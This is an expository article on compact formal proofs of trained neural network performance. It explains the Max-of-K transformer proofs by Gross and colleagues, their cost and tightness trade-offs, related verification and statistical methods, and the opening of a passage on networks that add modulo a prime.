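# Compact formal proofs about the behavior of small trained neural networks

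## What it means to prove something about a trained network

A compact proof is a mathematical guarantee about how a particular trained neural network behaves over a whole set of inputs, and a computer can check it with far less work than running the network on each input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) introduced the approach on very small networks that pick the largest of a few numbers. Later work extended it to networks that add modulo a prime number and to networks that multiply the elements of a finite group. The tasks are deliberately simple. Formal reasoning about software takes a lot of work even for ordinary programs, and Gross and his coauthors wanted the simplest setting in which to ask whether a trained network's behavior can be proved with less work than trying every input.

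In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross, whose background is in software verification, said the project started as an attempt to get proofs and became a way to measure understanding. Proofs about networks are hard to get, and how short and strong a proof is seems to depend on how well its author understands the network's inner workings. A proof can therefore be used to measure that understanding, even when nobody needs the guarantee.

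### Inside a small network

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses examples to adjust the weights in small steps until the formula's outputs mostly match the right answers, and then the weights stay fixed. The trained network is a fully specified mathematical object, so a claim about it is true or false in the same way as a claim about a polynomial. Proving such a claim is difficult because nobody chose the weights for reasons they could write down.

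The networks in this field pick one answer from a fixed list, such as the integers from 0 to 63. The network computes a number called a logit for each possible answer and outputs the answer with the largest logit. It is therefore right on an input if the correct answer's logit exceeds each of the others, which is a set of 63 inequalities when there are 64 possible answers.

Some of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input, which are words or word pieces in a language model and integers here. Its characteristic part, the attention head, computes a score for each position in the sequence, converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and outputs the average of the information at those positions, weighted by the shares. The conversion, called softmax, exponentiates each score and divides by the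 sum of the exponentials. A token whose score is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the share, and one whose score is higher by 5 gets about 148 times, so a head can easily give almost all of the weight to a single token.

The other common part is the ReLU layer. ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The group-multiplying networks that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied consist of one such layer. For inputs x and y, the logit of a candidate answer z is

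f(z | x, y) = β(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[ pᵢ(x) + qᵢ(y) ]

where i runs over the layer's units (its neurons) and β, u, p and q are tables of numbers that training filled in. Without ReLU the whole expression would be a plain sum, easy to bound. With it, each neuron switches on for some pairs of inputs and off for others, and Gross told Filan that such nonlinear steps seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress.

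A mechanistic interpretation is a description of the algorithm that the weights implement, such as "the head puts nearly all its attention on the largest number and copies it to the output". Researchers develop one by inspecting the weight matrices and interfering with parts of the network to see what breaks. The standards for accepting such a description are loose. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a 2026 paper, calls the field largely qualitative and notes that it has no shared definition of a mechanistic description. Wu and colleagues took up their problem because two earlier teams had studied the same kind of network on the same task and described different algorithms.

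### The theorem and the two parts of its proof

Gross and colleagues state all their theorems in one form:

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

Here M is the network with its actual weights. The input t and its correct label l are drawn together from a probability distribution D, the scoring function f compares the network's output with the label, and E takes the average over D. The left side is the network's true performance, and b is the lower bound to be proved. In nearly all the work so far, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D gives every possible input the same probability. In that case, the theorem means that the network is right on at least a fraction b of all inputs.

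The weights, the scoring function and the input distribution can all vary. Retraining from another random starting point gives different weights, and so a new theorem with a new b. The scoring function can be any measure that someone has formally specified, which allows many measures for arithmetic but far fewer for a property like honesty. The distribution can change because the proofs sort inputs into groups, bound the performance on each group and then take a weighted average, so anyone who cares more about one group can raise its weight. Gross and colleagues warn, though, that the bound may be poor if the new distribution is far from the one they designed the computation for.

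The proof has two parts. One is a certificate program, C, which takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a soundness argument, Q, which shows by ordinary mathematics that for every possible setting of the weights M′, C(M′) is no greater than the true performance of M′. Running C on the network in question, M, gives b = C(M), and the complete proof is Q and a record of that run.

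Q must hold for every possible setting of the weights, so it can't rely on the hunch about the network that C was built around. If the hunch is wrong, the bound may be weaker, but it is still true. For example, if C exploits the idea that attention goes to the largest number, and someone runs it on a network in which attention goes to the smallest, the bound drops, perhaps to zero. Wu and colleagues make the interpretation a separate input to their program, a verifier V. It takes the weights, the group and a string π that encodes the interpretation, and its output must not exceed the true accuracy, whatever π contains. Without this requirement, V could simply return an accuracy of 100% because π contained that number.

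Gross and colleagues take the length of the run of C as the length of the proof. They ignore Q, which takes some pages of mathematics and is the same for all networks of a given shape, because even a bare list of the weights is much longer than any reasonable Q. This convention suits any proof system in which checking time is proportional to proof length. They report the length both as a growth rate, in terms of the number of possible tokens and the sequence length, and as a count of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications.

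The length of a proof counts only the computation needed to check it, not the months a researcher spends studying weight matrices or the computation used to find a helpful object to include in the proof. When a certificate program uses a singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix into simple pieces, Gross and colleagues count the work of verifying that the pieces multiply back to the original, but not the work of finding them. A short proof can therefore have taken a great deal of work to discover.

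The other quantity is tightness, the proved bound divided by the true performance. If a network is right 98% of the time and the proved bound is 49%, the tightness is 0.5. The soundness arguments in the original paper are pen-and-paper mathematics, not proofs in a proof assistant, and the paper leaves the gap between computer arithmetic and real numbers to future work.

### From "at least 0%" to every input

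The shortest certificate program returns 0 as its lower bound on accuracy without reading the weights. It is sound, because no network is right less than 0% of the time, but useless. Bounds that are true but uninformative are called vacuous.

Brute force is the other extreme. It runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. The soundness argument is one line long, because the program's output equals the true accuracy by definition. A network that reads four integers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, and Gross told Filan that checking them all takes a minute or a minute and a half. Each additional integer multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so with twenty integers there are about 10³⁶, far too many to check.

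Other proofs fall between these two extremes. Running the network on half of all inputs, chosen from those it gets right, proves an accuracy of at least 50% with half the computation. Plotting the proven bound against computation gives a straight line from 0% up to the true accuracy, which Gross describes as the baseline for a proof that uses no understanding of the network. A compact proof has to give a better bound than this baseline does for the same amount of computation.

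This baseline is fairly easy to beat. A proof that uses a thousandth of the brute-force computation beats it by establishing an accuracy of 0.2%, and for a fixed amount of computation, the baseline gets closer to zero as the input space grows. Beating it shows that the proof uses some regularity in the network. Comparing proofs of similar length, or of similar tightness, is more informative for judging how good an interpretation is.

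### Pessimal ablation

A proof that examines fewer cases than there are inputs has to cover many inputs with one calculation. Gross and colleagues do this with pessimal ablation, a stricter version of a common interpretability experiment. Researchers often ablate part of a network by replacing its output with zero, its average, or its value on some other input, then checking whether the network still works. If it does, the part was probably unimportant. A pessimal ablation instead uses whatever value does the most damage. If the network still gives the right answer with the worst replacement, it also gives the right answer with the actual value, so there is no need to compute the actual value.

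Two averages from their networks illustrate this. One contribution to the logits comes from the attention head, which copies the number it attends to. With all attention on the correct number, this term puts the correct logit ahead of a wrong one by 21.68 on average. The other contribution, the "direct path", bypasses the attention head and depends only on the last number in the sequence. Its entries have an average size of about 2.54, and the interpretation treats them as irrelevant. Suppose the lead were always at least 21.68 and the entries were never larger than 2.54 in size. At worst, the direct path would lower the correct logit by 2.54 and raise a wrong one by 2.54. The lead would shrink to 16.60, so the correct logit would still be the largest, whatever the last number was.

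Now take a case where the copying term yields a lead of only 4. The worst direct path turns this into a deficit of 1.08. The program has to write the case off as an error, although in the real network the direct path may well be harmless there, or even help. Gaps of this kind between the proved bound and the true accuracy open up wherever a worst case stands in for a value that nobody looked up. (An actual proof also needs the smallest lead and the largest direct-path entry rather than averages, and it has to account for attention that strays to other numbers.)

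This pessimism saves computation. If each of the two terms can take 64 values, checking every combination takes 4,096 sums. Finding the worst value of one term takes 64 look-ups, and adding it to each value of the other takes 64 sums, for a total of 128 steps. The drawback is that one failing combination prevents the proof from covering the other 63 in its group. An interpretation helps by indicating which terms vary so little that using their worst values loses almost nothing. When there are still too many worst cases to check, Gross and colleagues replace the real input sequences with a smaller set of artificial ones, chosen so that good behavior on the artificial ones implies good behavior on the real ones.

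The same move works for error measured as a distance. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from the triangle inequality:

‖a(x) − y‖ ≤ ‖a(x) − â(x)‖ + ‖â(x) − y‖

with a(x) for the network's real output on input x, y for the correct output, and â(x) for the output that the interpretation predicts. The second term on the right is the error the network would have if the interpretation were exact, and it is cheap to evaluate. The first is the distance between interpretation and network, which the proof has to bound in the worst case. In this paper the interpretation comes from a crosscoder, an auxiliary model trained to reconstruct a network's internal values at many layers from a small number of active features. The paper works with small language models and is candid about the outcome: the bounds mean something within a single layer, but the first term grows so large over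 the full network that the overall bound is vacuous.

### Robustness checks, statistical bounds and ablation tests

People were proving things about trained networks long before 2024. Neural network verification is an established field with a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a comparison of tools for scalability and speed, with standard file formats for both networks and specifications. The previous round had 8 teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

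Gross and colleagues characterize most earlier verification work as concerning local robustness. The verifier takes one input, such as a photograph that the network classifies correctly, allows every pixel to change a little, and proves that no such change alters the classification. A basic technique is to compute with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between −0.1 and 0.1, then 2x − 3y lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The verifier repeats this layer by layer, splitting into cases when the input range of a ReLU includes both negative and positive values. Like a compact proof, this kind of proof concerns fixed weights and accounts for the worst case. However, it doesn't require understanding what the network has learned, and it covers only a small neighborhood of one input. Even certificates for a thousand photographs prove nothing about inputs outside those neighborhoods.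 A bound on overall accuracy covers the whole distribution but permits errors somewhere in it.

Learning theory offers statements about whole distributions, and the best-known family for large networks is PAC-Bayes bounds. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lists their ingredients: the average error on a random sample of n examples, the expected error on fresh examples, and two probability distributions over predictors, a prior and a posterior. A typical theorem bounds the expected error of a predictor drawn from the posterior by its sample error plus a penalty, which shrinks as n grows and increases with the distance between posterior and prior. The bound holds with high probability over the draw of the sample, so it can fail for some samples. A compact proof has no such probability of failure, and it concerns one set of weights rather than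 a randomly drawn predictor.

For large networks, the penalty is often so large that the bound guarantees nothing, which *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes mainly to the number of parameters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that many of the bounds that avoid this problem apply only to a randomized, quantized or compressed version of the network, as in one result for a language model whose weights had first been reduced to 2 bits each. The same paper offers bounds for unmodified trained networks, so this difference from compact proofs need not last. The statistical approach also has the advantage of needing only samples, while a compact proof needs an explicit description of the inputs and their correct answers. Such a description exists for "find the largest number" but for hardly any of the tasks people use networks for.

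An even simpler statistical alternative is to test the network on 10,000 random inputs. A standard inequality then places its true accuracy within about 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy, with 99% confidence. This would be enough if only average accuracy mattered. Gross gave Filan two reasons to want proofs: they handle edge cases that a sample can miss, and they give an automated interpretability system a target that it cannot meet by cheating. Filan objected that someone worried about rare disasters should not be looking at an accuracy rate. Gross replied that the same proof strategy can be used with all the weight placed on the dangerous inputs, but conceded that the bounds might then be much worse.

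Causal scrubbing comes closest to compact proofs in purpose, because it also tests an interpretation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an interpretation as a claim about which internal values of a network can be swapped for values from other inputs without changing its behavior. The experimenter makes these swaps at random and measures how much of the behavior survives. This gives a score for the interpretation but no guarantee about the network, because random swaps show what typically happens when the supposedly irrelevant parts vary and may never produce the harmful combination. Pessimal ablation searches for that combination. It also penalizes complexity in the interpretation, which is why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of accuracy and simplicity together. However, Redwood Research was able to apply causal scrubbing to a small language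 model and get an informative answer.

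## A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues call the task of finding the largest of K whole numbers Max-of-K, and they mostly used K = 4 and numbers from 0 to 63. They chose four because it was the longest sequence length for which a brute-force proof was still feasible, and they wanted the exact accuracy for comparison. They trained networks from 151 random seeds. They trained each one on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones, and training took less than an hour on a single processor. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all sequences.

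### Three paths from input to output

These networks are about as small as a transformer can be. They have one layer with a single attention head and no ReLU layer, so softmax is the only nonlinear step. Each network represents an input number by a list of 32 learned values, called its embedding, and adds a second list of 32 values for the number's position in the sequence. The network gives its answer at the last position. The number in that position is called the query token, and the attention scores depend on how its embedding combines with the embedding of every number in the sequence, including its own.

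Everything apart from softmax is linear, so Gross and colleagues could multiply weight matrices together and separate the computation into three paths. The QK circuit produces the attention scores. The OV circuit turns the numbers that receive attention into logits. The direct path carries the query token to the output without going through the head. If we ignore positions, each path amounts to a table with 64 rows and 64 columns:

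logit(z) = D(q, z) + Σᵢ αᵢ · V(tᵢ, z)

αᵢ = exp S(q, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp S(q, tⱼ)

Here z is a candidate answer, q is the query token, tᵢ is the number in position i, and αᵢ is its share of the attention. S, V and D are the tables for the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path, respectively. Positions add two much smaller tables, one for the scores and one for the logits.

### Attention to large numbers, then copying

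In the QK table, the score hardly depends on the query token and rises steadily with the number that receives the attention. A singular value decomposition confirms this. It writes the table as a sum of pieces, each a column of values multiplied by a row of values. The largest piece is about 620 times the size of the second, so it closely approximates the whole table. It is almost constant across query tokens and increases with the number that receives the attention. Each increase of one in that number adds 1.236 to the score on average. Since exp(1.236) is about 3.44, each number gets roughly 3.4 times the attention of the number just below it.

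The OV table copies numbers, because the entry for each row's own number is usually the largest in that row, by an average of 21.68. Copying fails for the numbers from 0 to about 6, but this hardly affects accuracy, because only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of those numbers. A training run of 384,000 random sequences contains about 55 such sequences, which may be why the networks never learned to copy these numbers reliably.

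The remaining tables contribute little. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the scores to zero, average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The direct path mainly adds a slight bias toward larger answers, whatever the query token.

The slides for Gross's seminar talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* give a real output for the input 40, 62, 3, 0. The logit is 32.6 for 62, 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63. Practically all the attention must be on 62, since the next largest number is 22 lower, yet 62 leads 61 by 15.8 and 63 by 32.0. Leads vary widely around the average of 21.68, and a proof has to hold for the smallest ones.

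### Two inputs by hand

The averages still give a rough estimate of the network's output on a given input. For the input 12, 11, 10, 9, the attention weights relative to that of 12 are 1, 0.291, 0.084 and 0.025, each 3.44 times smaller than the one before. Dividing by their sum, about 1.4, gives shares of 71.5%, 20.8%, 6.0% and 1.8%. If a number with all the attention would raise its own logit by 21.68 relative to every other, and a smaller share raises it proportionally less, then the logit of 12 rises by 15.5, that of 11 by 4.5, that of 10 by 1.3 and that of 9 by 0.4. The network then answers 12, whose logit is 11.0 higher than that of 11. If the direct path lowered the logit of 12 by its typical 2.54 and raised that of 11 by the same amount, the difference would still be 5.9.

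Now take 12, 11, 11, 11. Each 11 gets less than a third of the attention that the 12 gets, but there are three of them, and all three raise the same logit. The 12 ends up with 53.4% of the attention and the 11s together with 46.6%. The lead is only 1.5, and the same unfavorable direct path would turn it into a deficit of 3.6. In general, with n copies of the next number down and no other competition, the lead is

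21.68 · (3.44 − n) / (3.44 + n)

which is 11.9 for one copy, 5.7 for two and 1.5 for three.

This margin would vanish if the step from 11 to 12 added only 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) to the score instead of 1.24, because three copies of 11 would then match the maximum. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the increase per unit averages 1.22 over pairs of numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so a step that small would not be unusual. The difficulty disappears quickly as the copies get further from the maximum, and for 12, 10, 10, 10 the lead is back up to 12.9.

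### The cubic proof

The brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) FLOPs. The number of FLOPs grows as v^(K+1)·K·d, where v is the number of possible tokens and d is the width of the network, here 32. The next proof is called cubic because the computation it requires grows only with the cube of v.

It relies on what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the maximum, the query token and one other. To make a sequence pure, one keeps the query token and every copy of the maximum in place, then fills the remaining positions with copies of a single number that already appeared in one of them. The theorem is that if the network is right on all the pure sequences made this way, it is also right on the original sequence.

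An attention head computes a weighted average, which never exceeds the largest value being averaged, so the worst case puts all the weight on that value. Applying this fact directly would give a bound of 0%, because it allows for a head that pays no attention to the sequence's maximum and so gets the answer wrong. The argument therefore has to use the fact that softmax ties the weights to the numbers in the sequence.

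Pick a wrong answer z, and let m be the true maximum. Attention to a number t favors z over m by v(t) = V(t, z) − V(t, m). The head as a whole favors z by the weighted average

s = Σᵢ wᵢ v(tᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(a(tᵢ) + bᵢ)

where a(t) is the score that the number t receives and bᵢ is the small extra score for position i. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

Σᵢ exp(bᵢ) · exp(a(tᵢ)) · (v(tᵢ) − s) = 0

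Each term is a factor for the position times a factor for the number. Now look at the positions that hold neither the maximum nor the query token. Among the numbers there, take the one with the largest value of exp(a(t))·(v(t) − s) and put it in all of these positions. No term becomes smaller, so the sum is now at least zero, and the new weighted average is therefore at least s. The new sequence is pure, and its head output favors z at least as strongly as before. The direct path has not changed, because the query token is the same. If m beats z on this pure sequence, it also beats z on the original one. (Gross and colleagues prove this by a longer route, making two positions equal at a time.)

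The program saves work by counting sequences instead of checking each one. Suppose the maximum is 12, the query token is 9, and exactly two of the other three positions hold something smaller than 12. There are 3 ways to choose the two positions and 12² ways to fill them, which makes 432 sequences. The program makes only twelve checks, one for each number from 0 to 11. If the check for 11 fails and the rest pass, the network gets every sequence that uses only the numbers from 0 to 10 in those two positions right, which certifies 3 × 11² = 363 sequences. The program counts the other 69 as errors, including 12, 11, 3, 9, which the network very likely gets right.

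The order of the numbers still matters slightly, because of the position scores. A given set of numbers can have up to (K − 1)! arrangements, which is 6 for K = 4 and about 10¹⁷ for K = 20. Gross and colleagues prove that the worst arrangement puts the copies of the third number in either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring positions, so the program tries just these two. Position also has a small effect on the logits, for which the program assumes that all the attention goes to the most harmful position.

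This proof gives an average bound of 0.953 at about 2²⁵ FLOPs, or 34 million. It needs little interpretation beyond the split into paths and the observation that positions hardly matter, which shows where the proof can assume the worst case without losing too much accuracy. The bound still loses some accuracy because one bad number disqualifies every sequence that contains it in one of the free positions, as in the example. The program also finds the worst wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each number that receives attention, then adds their effects even when the wrong answers differ.

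At this size, the convexity theorem accounts for only part of the drop from 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵ FLOPs, a factor of four million. Gross puts the number of cases in the cubic proof at 1,048,576, one sixteenth of the number of sequences. Much of the saving comes from computing the tables once and then looking values up, which a brute-force program could also do. By a rough count, that program would need two operations for each of 64 logits and 4 positions on 2²⁴ sequences, or about 2³³ FLOPs in total. The reduction in cases becomes the main effect only for longer sequences.

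### Below cubic: leaving a gap

Gross told Filan that to find shorter proofs, he would set a limit on length, such as at most quadratic in the number of tokens, and then see how much of the variation in each part of the network he could capture within it. A quadratic limit allows the program to go through all pairs of a maximum and a query token, but not every possible third number for each pair.

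The interpretation suggests a way to avoid this. Attention falls so fast as numbers get smaller that a number well below the maximum hardly influences the result, whatever its row in the OV table contains. In the most closely examined network, full attention on the maximum typically puts the right logit at least 7 ahead of every wrong one. Full attention on a smaller number could typically favor some wrong answer by about 43. But a number one unit below the maximum gets only about a third of the maximum's attention, which reduces the 43 to about 13. At three units below, the figure is about 1.1, and at four units below, it is about 0.3.

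For each maximum, query token and count of smaller numbers, the program therefore uses a gap g and treats all numbers at or below the maximum minus g together. It assumes that each of them harms the logits as much as the most harmful one and receives as much attention as the one that receives the most, even if these are two different numbers. If the correct answer still has the highest logit under these assumptions, the program counts every sequence in that group as correct. It counts sequences with a number inside the gap as errors.

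A separate search finds the gaps, which are typically between 1 and 5. A badly chosen gap, like a wrong interpretation, weakens the bound but cannot make it false. The proof has to include the table of gaps and check what it implies, but it doesn't have to include the search. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a naive search takes longer than the entire brute-force proof, but they think it would be easy to speed up. In the network they examined most closely, relying on gaps leaves out about 6.9% of sequences, before any losses from other steps.

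### The mean+diff trick

A second obstacle is that the direct path depends on the query token and the wrong answer, while copying depends on the maximum and the wrong answer. Their sum involves three quantities, and trying all combinations would again be cubic. A plain pessimal ablation takes the worst case of each part separately:

max [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≤ max f(x, y) + max g(y, z)

where f is the direct path, g is copying, x is the query token, y is the wrong answer and z is the maximum. This is sound but can be very loose, because the two maxima on the right may use different values of y. It adds the damage that the direct path does through one wrong answer to the damage that copying does through another.

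The direct path, though, barely depends on x. Let f̄(y) be the average of f(x, y) over all query tokens. Adding and subtracting it changes nothing:

f(x, y) + g(y, z) = [f̄(y) + g(y, z)] + [f(x, y) − f̄(y)]

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so

max [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≤ max [f̄(y) + g(y, z)] + max [f(x, y) − f̄(y)]

Each bracket on the right contains at most two of the three variables, so the amount of computation stays quadratic. The new bound uses the same wrong answer for the average direct path and copying, and takes a separate worst case only for the small deviation. If f never differs from its average by more than e, the new bound exceeds the true maximum by at most 2e. The inequality still holds if f varies a lot with x, but it may then be looser than the simple one.

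Suppose there are two wrong answers. For the first, the direct path contributes 10 or 11, depending on the query token, and copying contributes 0 or 1, depending on the maximum token. For the second, the direct path contributes 0 or 1 and copying contributes 10 or 11. The total is never more than 12, but maximizing the two contributions separately gives a bound of 11 + 11 = 22. The mean+diff trick first averages the direct path over query tokens, which gives 10.5 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second. Adding the largest copying contribution gives 11.5 for either answer. The direct path exceeds its average by at most 0.5, so the bound is 11.5 + 0.5 = 12.

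The program also applies the trick to the share of attention on the maximum, which it averages over query tokens. The trick raises the subcubic proof's accuracy bound from 0.349 to 0.702, and the proof takes about 2²¹ (two million) FLOPs either way. About half of the certified accuracy therefore comes from using the fact that one table varies much more in one direction than in the other.

### Low-rank approximation and the max row-diff trick

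The remaining strategies are meant to avoid multiplying matrices in full. The QK table is the product of four matrices: the embeddings, two 32-by-32 matrices inside the head, and the embeddings again. Because a single piece accounts for nearly the whole table, the program can compute the leading pieces exactly and only limit the effect of the remainder. Softmax depends only on differences between scores in the same row, so the program needs to limit the largest difference between two entries in any row of the remainder.

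One such limit comes from the largest singular value of the matrix. Two entries in the same row can't differ by more than √2 times that value. In the most closely examined network, the largest actual difference in the remainder is 1.85, while this method gives a limit of 10.7.

The max row-diff trick does better. Write the remainder as a product AB. Then

(AB)ᵣᵢ − (AB)ᵣⱼ = Σₖ Aᵣₖ (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ) ≤ Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · maxᵢⱼ (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ)

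The program finds the largest difference within each row of B once and reuses it for every row of A, which avoids computing the product AB. This gives a limit of 7.94, or 5.67 after the two leading pieces are removed from all four matrices. Both limits apply to scores before the network divides them by √32, about 5.66. The division reduces the limit of 5.67 to 1.0, slightly less than the 1.22 gap between the scores of neighboring numbers, so the program has to allow for a smaller number drawing as much attention as one almost a full unit larger.

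With this trick, the low-rank treatment of the QK circuit lowers the accuracy bound only slightly, from 0.702 to 0.675. With the singular-value limit alone, the bound is 0.284. For the direct path, the bound is 0.633 with the max row-diff trick and 0.0000034 without it. The second figure corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. There are 64 sequences that repeat one number four times, and the networks fail to copy about seven of the numbers, so the proof probably certifies only the roughly 57 repeated sequences that the networks get right.

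| Proof | Growth of cost | FLOPs | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(K+1)·K·d | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | v³K² | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Subcubic | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Subcubic without mean+diff | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Low-rank QK | v²K² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Low-rank direct path | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.633 |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | v²K² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.610 |
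| Quadratic QK | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.316 |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.283 |

The quadratic versions in the last two rows never multiply out the attention matrices, and they lose about half the bound because small errors compound. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, of which 100 are subcubic variants that combine these ideas in different ways. They used all of them to examine how proof length relates to understanding.

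The low-rank proofs are not shorter at this size, and low-rank QK needs slightly more FLOPs than the plain subcubic proof. The number of tokens is only twice the width of the network, so replacing v²d with vd² at best halves one term, and the program also has to verify the singular value decomposition. The method would shorten the proof for a network with many more tokens than its width, as in language models.

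Gross and colleagues worked out their interpretation on one of the 151 networks and then ran the proofs on all of them. With one of the low-rank QK strategies, the bound for that network is 0.784, while the average over all seeds is 0.661 with a standard deviation of 0.035. This difference may be luck, or the strategies may fit the network that inspired them better than the rest. The strategies do carry over to networks that nobody had studied in detail, but with somewhat looser bounds.

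### Copying resists compression

The v²d term in every row of the table except brute force and cubic comes from the OV circuit. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound this circuit without multiplying its matrices together.

Attention only has to arrange the numbers on a scale, so a single piece captures nearly all of the QK table. Copying has to keep 64 numbers apart while passing them through a layer only 32 values wide. The OV table therefore can't consist of 64 independent directions, one per number, and no single piece dominates it either. The paper links the failure to compress this part to a gap in understanding, because it establishes that the table copies but not how the weights copy so many numbers through so few dimensions.

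The max row-diff trick doesn't obviously help here, because the large differences within a row are the behavior the proof has to establish. Gross and colleagues thought they would need a more elaborate method based on convex hulls. The convex hull of a group of points is the set of all their weighted averages. In his slides, Gross listed such a proof as work in progress, with a target complexity of v²K² + vd², and the paper still described the analysis as unfinished.

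### Longer sequences

Gross and colleagues also trained 604 networks on longer sequences, using 151 seeds for each of four configurations, and reused their proof strategies. Checking every input is infeasible for these networks, so they estimated the true accuracy by importance sampling, which draws some inputs more often than others and weights the results to correct for this. The proved bounds don't depend on these estimates.

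| K | Tokens | Estimated accuracy | Cubic bound | Subcubic bound | Brute-force FLOPs | Cubic FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.705 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ |
| 10 | 64 | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ |
| 10 | 128 | 0.997 | 0.882 | 0.622 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.561 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ |

At K = 20 the advantage over brute force is no longer a matter of efficient bookkeeping. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes, while brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. (In the interview with Filan, Gross compared it to training GPT-4, which by the paper's own count is far too low.)

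The gap between the cubic bound and the true accuracy grows from about 5 percentage points at K = 4 to 11 at K = 20. A likely reason is that twenty random numbers between 0 and 63 are about three units apart on average, so the second-largest is often close to the largest, and the proofs are weakest in such cases. The mean+diff trick also helps less at K = 20, where it raises the subcubic bound from 0.486 to 0.561, than at K = 4, where it doubles the bound.

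Longer sequences also make the problem with repeated runners-up worse. With nineteen copies of the next number down, the maximum would need more than nineteen times the attention of each copy to outweigh them, compared with more than three times at K = 4. But there are only 1,260 such sequences among some 10³⁶, so a network could fail on all of them without visibly affecting its accuracy or the bound.

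## A network that adds modulo a prime

The Max-of-K networks contain no ReLU layer. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that does most of its computation in one. Its task is addition modulo 59. Given two integers a and b from 0 to 58, it must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11.

A ReLU layer is hard to compress because the input determines which neurons are on. Consecutive linear steps combine into a single matrix, as they did in the Max-of-K networks, so a chain of n steps with m-by-m matrices takes only m² numbers to describe. With a ReLU between the steps, the matrices can't be combined before the input is known, and the description needs all n·m² numbers.

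Softmax is also nonlinear, but the cubic Max-of-K proof could use the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. A ReLU layer's output is instead a sum of hundreds of positive and negative terms that largely cancel. A proof that uses the worst case for each term separately does not account for this cancellation.

### The clock and the pizza

Earlier researchers had found two algorithms for this task, both of which place the integers around a circle. Each integer a sits at the angle ka, where k, called a frequency, is a whole multiple of 2π/59. Adding the angles of two integers gives the angle of their sum modulo 59, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

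Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, described the "clock" algorithm. The network multiplies the coordinates of the points for a and b in such a way that the result is the point at angle k(a + b), and it compares this point with the one for each candidate answer c:

logit(c) = cos(k(a + b − c))

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found the "pizza" algorithm in networks whose attention is constant. These networks average the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on the line through the center at angle k(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(k(a − b)/2)| from the center, and the ReLU layer then doubles the angle:

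logit(c) = |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

The pizza algorithm has trouble with pairs on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the center and all the logits are close to zero. Both algorithms need several frequencies, because with only one, the closest wrong answer's logit is lower than the right answer's by just 0.6% of the peak. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in a pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

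Both accounts describe what enters the ReLU layer and what leaves it, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Zhong and colleagues showed how absolute values could double an angle, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, but the circuits in their trained networks were more complicated. According to Yip and colleagues, Zhong's group confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every input, which gives no compression. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives an explicit formula for networks that use squaring instead of ReLU, but Yip and colleagues thought there was too little evidence that trained networks follow it.

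### One frequency per neuron, and a doubled phase

Yip and colleagues fixed the attention at ½ for every token, so the four attention heads only average their inputs. The ReLU layer has 512 neurons. They trained the main model on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, until it was right on all of them, and trained 150 more from other random seeds. Apart from a small contribution that bypasses the layer, the logits are

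logit(c) ≈ Σᵢ Wᵢ(c) · ReLU[ ½uᵢ(a) + ½uᵢ(b) ]

where uᵢ is a table of what each integer contributes to neuron i, and Wᵢ is a table of what neuron i contributes to each answer.

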